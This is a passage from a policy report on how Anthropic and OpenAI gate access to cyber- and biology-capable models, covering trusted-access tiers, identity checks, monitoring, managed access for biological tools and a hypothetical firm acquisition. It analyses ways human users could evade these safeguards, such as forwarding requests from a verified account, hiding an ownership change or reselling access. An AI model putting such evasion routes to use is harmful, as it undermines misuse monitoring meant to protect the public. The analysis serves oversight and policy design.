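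Anthropic also keeps participants' data by default, so that it can look for misuse and have people review suspicious activity. This is its main way of noticing that someone is using an approved account for an unapproved purpose. But some customers are exempt and can use the programme internally without Anthropic retaining any data. Under a new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, customers will store the data in cloud infrastructure they control and, by default, carry out any human review themselves. This is a reasonable way to protect a bank's secrets from its supplier, but it works badly if the employee who reviews the warnings is the one misusing the model.

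An approved firm may use the model only on its own code and systems unless Anthropic separately approves each service the firm offers to customers. Without this rule, a firm could pass one vetting check and then use the model for anyone. In what Anthropic calls a managed service, the firm's staff run the model and customers receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Serving customers without approval is grounds for removal from the programme.

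Products carry more risk than services because no employee stands between the customer and the model. Anthropic argues in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users can prompt a model directly, and that the risk is much lower if they can receive only a patch or an alert. The company has begun accepting applications for defensive products whose customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. It doesn't yet allow products that customers can prompt. Those products would be hard to tell apart from the resellers' transfer stations.

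Customers who receive only finished work could still divert some of it. A patch is fairly safe to hand over, but a report listing unrepaired flaws is useful to an attacker, and a dishonest customer could submit somebody else's code as its own.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started earlier, with individuals. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published on 5 February, explains that a request such as "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from the code's owner or from someone planning to attack it. Because the wording doesn't show which, OpenAI proposed to consider who was asking. Users who verified their identity would meet fewer refusals, and teams that needed more access could ask for an invitation. OpenAI still prohibited stealing data, making or spreading malware, and testing systems without permission.

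On 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams (*Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). Users in the highest tier could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of OpenAI's general model trained to refuse fewer security requests. It could, for example, examine compiled software for malware without the source code.

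Individuals proved their identity with a photo of a government document, which the company Persona processed (Willison, 2026). Businesses applied through an OpenAI representative, according to SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's release with Anthropic's more restricted release of Mythos Preview.

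In May OpenAI began a limited preview of a successor (OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026)). In August it introduced two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, along with GPT-5.6-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered 1.5% of requests for advanced work, such as combining several exploits or getting around a login. The version for Blue users answered 2%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, for Red users, answered 95%.

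For this kind of work, a user gained almost nothing by passing the Blue check. That makes sense if OpenAI expects a few of its thousands of Blue users to be dishonest. The small gain would disappoint a defender who wants to find out whether a flaw can be exploited. Blue may help much more with ordinary tasks such as analysing malware, which this test didn't measure.

By late November the programme had the following structure, according to OpenAI.

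| Access | Who can get it | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on several general models, but not on GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations, with rare exceptions for individuals | GPT-5.6-Cyber, and fewer refusals on general models including GPT-6.2 Astra |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations with a separate approval | A newer model specialised in security |

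OpenAI has good reason to keep the Astra models' full abilities out of Blue. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). With suitable tools, it can find unknown flaws in several well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person directing each step.

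Individuals now need a physical security key as well as an identity check, and existing users had until 1 October to get one (OpenAI). This makes logins somewhat harder to share, because a reseller can give the same password to a hundred customers but can't copy the key. The key's owner can still log in and forward other people's requests. OpenAI forbids this but has to detect it through monitoring.

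Like Anthropic, OpenAI bars users from reselling their access or building it into products for customers. It makes exceptions through a partner programme, which lets approved companies such as Cisco and Cloudflare use the models in their own products (TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*).

The two companies differ most in the access they give individuals. Anthropic lets them use its strongest public model for defensive work, while OpenAI keeps its ordinary safeguards on its strongest models until an organisation qualifies for Red. Anthropic therefore relies more on its classifiers to distinguish defence from attack, and OpenAI's example about finding vulnerabilities suggests that this is hard to do.

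### Access for biologists

Individual requests in biology can also look innocent. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes someone in a barred region who used American servers and an automatically generated account to reach Claude. Anthropic also found requests through a platform that served many life scientists, including virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions. Such a platform can hide individual scientists from the developer, much as a reseller does.

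OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind model family helps life scientists analyse genetic data, design proteins and plan experiments. Amgen and Moderna were among its early customers. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) lists three requirements for an organisation: it must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and restrict access to approved users in a secure setting.

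GPT-Rosalind also has two tiers, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. Discovery uses an older model and covers everyday work such as reviewing papers and interpreting laboratory protocols. Research gives access to stronger models for frontier biology, after a further review. OpenAI monitors Discovery users more closely, which partly makes up for checking them less thoroughly.

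Approval for one university department doesn't extend to the others, and approved organisations can't let outsiders use the model. These rules should make it harder to hide users behind a research platform.

Biologists can also apply for fewer restrictions on OpenAI's general models. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks organisations to confirm that they have controls against misuse by their own staff and a named person responsible for them. Organisations must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect unauthorised access or misuse. Few arms agreements in earlier sections set such a short deadline, but the 24 hours begin only when the organisation suspects something.

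Anthropic's equivalent is the Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government. Fable sends professional research questions in biology to weaker Opus models. Approved scientists can instead ask Mythos, with safeguards meant for professional research. Its cybersecurity and other safeguards remain in place. Anthropic had enrolled the first participants by August 2026. At release, only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1.

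Patients and students shouldn't need the access programme. In August Anthropic cut how often Fable switched to a weaker model on biology questions by about 85% in its tests, mostly to help people with health and educational questions (Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026)). The developer has fewer people to vet if the filter is more accurate for everyone.

The most systematic proposal is *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that also works on biological threats. It covers specialised models trained on biological data, such as those that predict how a mutation changes a virus, and bases access on the tool's risk and on whether the user gets the whole model or only API access.

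| Risk of the tool | Who may have the whole model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3, medium | Legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to use it |

A level 1 tool might predict whether a protein will interact with another molecule, while a level 4 tool might be trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and tested against new laboratory data about their variants. To confirm that a user is legitimate, a developer might check their email address and institutional affiliation. If the user must also give a reason for access, the developer would look at government identification or publications as well. For a specific project, it could ask for the grant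 documents and contact a colleague who knows the plans.

Above level 1, API access requires one step less checking than access to the whole model, for much the same reasons Shevlane gave for hosting. Carter and Butchello based their framework on interviews, case studies and a workshop, and present it as a starting point. They don't test how many dangerous users the checks would stop.

### Small models that anyone can download

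Many biological models are already public, and Carter and Butchello accept that a developer probably can't withdraw a model after releasing it in full. Biological models are also often small. *Made with Fable 5.1* lists seven open-source models for proteins and genetics, from ChromBPNet, with 6 million parameters, to a version of Evo 2 with 40 billion. At four bytes per parameter, ChromBPNet takes up 24 megabytes, which is small enough to email. With a network limit of one megabit a second, stealing Kimi K3 would take 144 days, but stealing ChromBPNet would take only about three minutes.

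The developers also tend to be small. A university laboratory can check users while the student who built the tool is still there, but it may have nobody to do it five years later. Carter and Butchello therefore want funders to pay for shared platforms that host the models and check users. Hosting also helps honest scientists who lack the computers or skills to run a model themselves.

Even if a laboratory withholds a model's weights, it may release enough for others to recreate the model. Scientists usually publish their code and data so that others can check the results, and a competent person can use that code and data to train an equivalent model. This is prohibitively expensive for the largest models but not for one with a few million parameters.

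Most small biological models probably don't need an access scheme. NTI gives a general model of many organisms' genes that nobody has tested in a laboratory as an example of level 2. But if someone publishes a level 4 model without an access scheme, adding tiers later can't restrict it.

Developers of general AI models can decide who gets their models' expert help with public protein-design tools. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 some open-source programs of this kind, and nearly half of its designs bound to their targets, compared with the usual 10% to 15%. Anyone can download the programs, but only approved users can have Mythos operate them. This control will become less effective as open-weight models get better at the same work.

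### When an approved firm is sold

The following hypothetical case combines the cyber rules. A penetration-testing firm has Red Team Access for 40 testers and a separate approval to use Claude for its customers. In March a larger company buys the firm. In June, 20 of the testers leave and start a rival firm.

The buyer's own accounts get no new access in March, because the approval covers only the firm's existing account. But that account keeps working under its new owner. If a Chinese company owns a majority of the buyer, Anthropic's ownership rule forbids the access, but Anthropic can't enforce the rule until it learns of the sale. The firm's CREST accreditation may also still be formally valid, even though the buyer now decides which customers to serve.

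When the 20 testers leave in June, they should lose their company email and devices. Any API key they copied under the seven-day rule would soon stop working, and if the firm had turned keys off, there would be none to copy. But their accounts stay open until the firm's administrator closes them. If the administrator is also leaving, or the buyer's staff don't know which accounts exist, a former employee may be able to log in for months.

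The buyer might fill the 20 empty places with its own staff. Those staff would have to meet the security requirements and belong to the team named in the application, but the buyer could move them into that team. Half the approved team could then be people who had no part in the work that earned the approval.

The new company starts without any special access. That is much better than what happened in Syria, where the Levant Front acquired fighters and possibly missiles from Harakat Hazm. The company's founders can apply for Defense Access and may have it within days. For Red Team Access, the rule for small firms would make them wait until the company is a year old, but they could also qualify with one recent CVE credit in the company's name, which 20 good testers could probably earn in a few weeks. Anthropic would then vet the new company in its current form, although a credit for finding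 a flaw shows skill rather than honesty.

The new company must also apply before it uses Claude for clients. The old firm keeps its approval for the service it described, but the buyer must ask before including Claude in a different service. No one can recover the exploits and reports that the testers remember or have copied.

Anthropic retains the old firm's requests unless the firm has an exemption, and might notice that half the users have changed. But testing firms hire and lose people all the time, and the new staff would send much the same requests. Monitoring would detect a tester attacking a hospital more easily than a change of owner.

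The most important information therefore has to come from the firm. OpenAI's terms for Trusted Access for Cyber require customers to report any material change to what they said in their application, and failing to do so is a serious breach of contract. If someone misuses a customer's access in breach of the terms, the customer must also cover other people's claims against OpenAI, without the usual limits on liability. This gives a wealthy buyer a strong reason to take the terms seriously, but a failing firm has much less to lose. Anthropic's public rules don't mention a duty to report a sale, though the terms that applicants accept may include one.

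A firm may also keep quiet about a sale because it fears a new review will interrupt its work. A developer could rely less on the firm's honesty by checking company registers and making every approval expire. With yearly reviews, a sale at a random time would go unnoticed for six months on average. Quarterly reviews would cut this to about six weeks, but the developer would have to do four times as many, and Anthropic already has a queue for Red Team Access.

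### AI companies as gatekeepers

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, published in June 2026, argues that the two companies now help decide which defenders can use the best tools. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Security companies, which used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, now also compete on access to models.

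AI developers have a conflict of interest when they decide who gets access, because they sell security products too. Since August, Anthropic's Claude Security has used Mythos 5 to scan customers' code. A start-up that wants to use Mythos in a competing scanner needs Anthropic's approval. Anthropic wrote the rules for both products, although Claude Security follows similar restrictions in that its customers receive findings and suggested patches without prompting Mythos directly.

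OpenAI said in April that it didn't think it was "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It promised clear, objective criteria and more automated checks. These work for confirming a passport, but OpenAI also considers how much an applicant can strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, which requires somebody's judgement.

Published criteria are still an improvement on private selection. A testing firm can now see that it needs an accreditation or a CVE credit, whereas nobody could look up how to join Glasswing. But meeting the criteria doesn't guarantee approval, and a rejected applicant's main option is to reapply after seven days. An appeal to someone outside Anthropic would answer the objection better, particularly for applicants that compete with it.

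Defenders without access also depend on those with access to share what they find. In May a member of Congress, Josh Gottheimer, wrote to Anthropic that no organisation's contract should prevent it from warning others about urgent risks, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic changed its rules that month so that partners could share important findings outside the programme.

### Small and foreign applicants

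OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind in the United States on 16 April and opened it worldwide on 11 September, so foreign scientists waited almost five months for it. OpenAI's separate plan for academic laboratories still covers only US universities. Anthropic also started its most capable programmes with American organisations, partly because the US government helps decide who can join.

Carter and Butchello warn that tests of legitimacy tend to favour established, wealthy institutions over new ones and those in poorer countries. A scientist at a small institute in Kenya, for example, may have a good reason to study a local virus but few publications and no well-known employer. Carter and Butchello suggest flexible criteria, and one of their interviewees wanted a person to review applications instead of an automatic check. Human review is fairer but slower, and reviewers who make exceptions for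 unusual applicants will sometimes approve someone who is lying.

Security access is easier for small applicants, because individuals can get Defense Access or Daybreak Blue without an employer. A two-day wait is short for planned work but long during an attack, such as the one in which closed models refused to help Hugging Face, so defenders need to apply before an emergency.

### Promises about security

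Much of the security in these programmes depends on customers telling the truth. A company that applies for Red Team Access attests that it checks its employees' backgrounds and controls their devices, but Anthropic doesn't say that it sends anyone to inspect. End-use certificates have the same weakness because they also rely on the customer's statements.

Software can enforce some of the promises, however. Anthropic's console counts a workspace's users and keeps the workspace inactive until it meets the technical requirements. OpenAI says it verifies the security setup of organisations approved for GPT-6 Cyber, and the API accepts their requests only from approved network addresses. But a console cannot verify that a background check took place or was done well.

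### Missing figures

Neither company appears to publish how many applicants it refuses, how often it revokes access, or how much misuse it finds in each tier, so outsiders can read the rules but can't tell how strictly the companies apply them. The State Department, by contrast, reports how many of its Blue Lantern checks have unfavorable results.

The companies have some reason for secrecy, because a detailed account of rejected applications would help dishonest applicants. Yearly totals for each tier would reveal very little, but they could be hard to interpret, since a tier with no revocations might have honest users or poor monitoring. The time between the start of misuse and its discovery would be more informative. If OpenAI or Anthropic usually finds a misused account within a day, it can safely admit many more people than if it takes three months.
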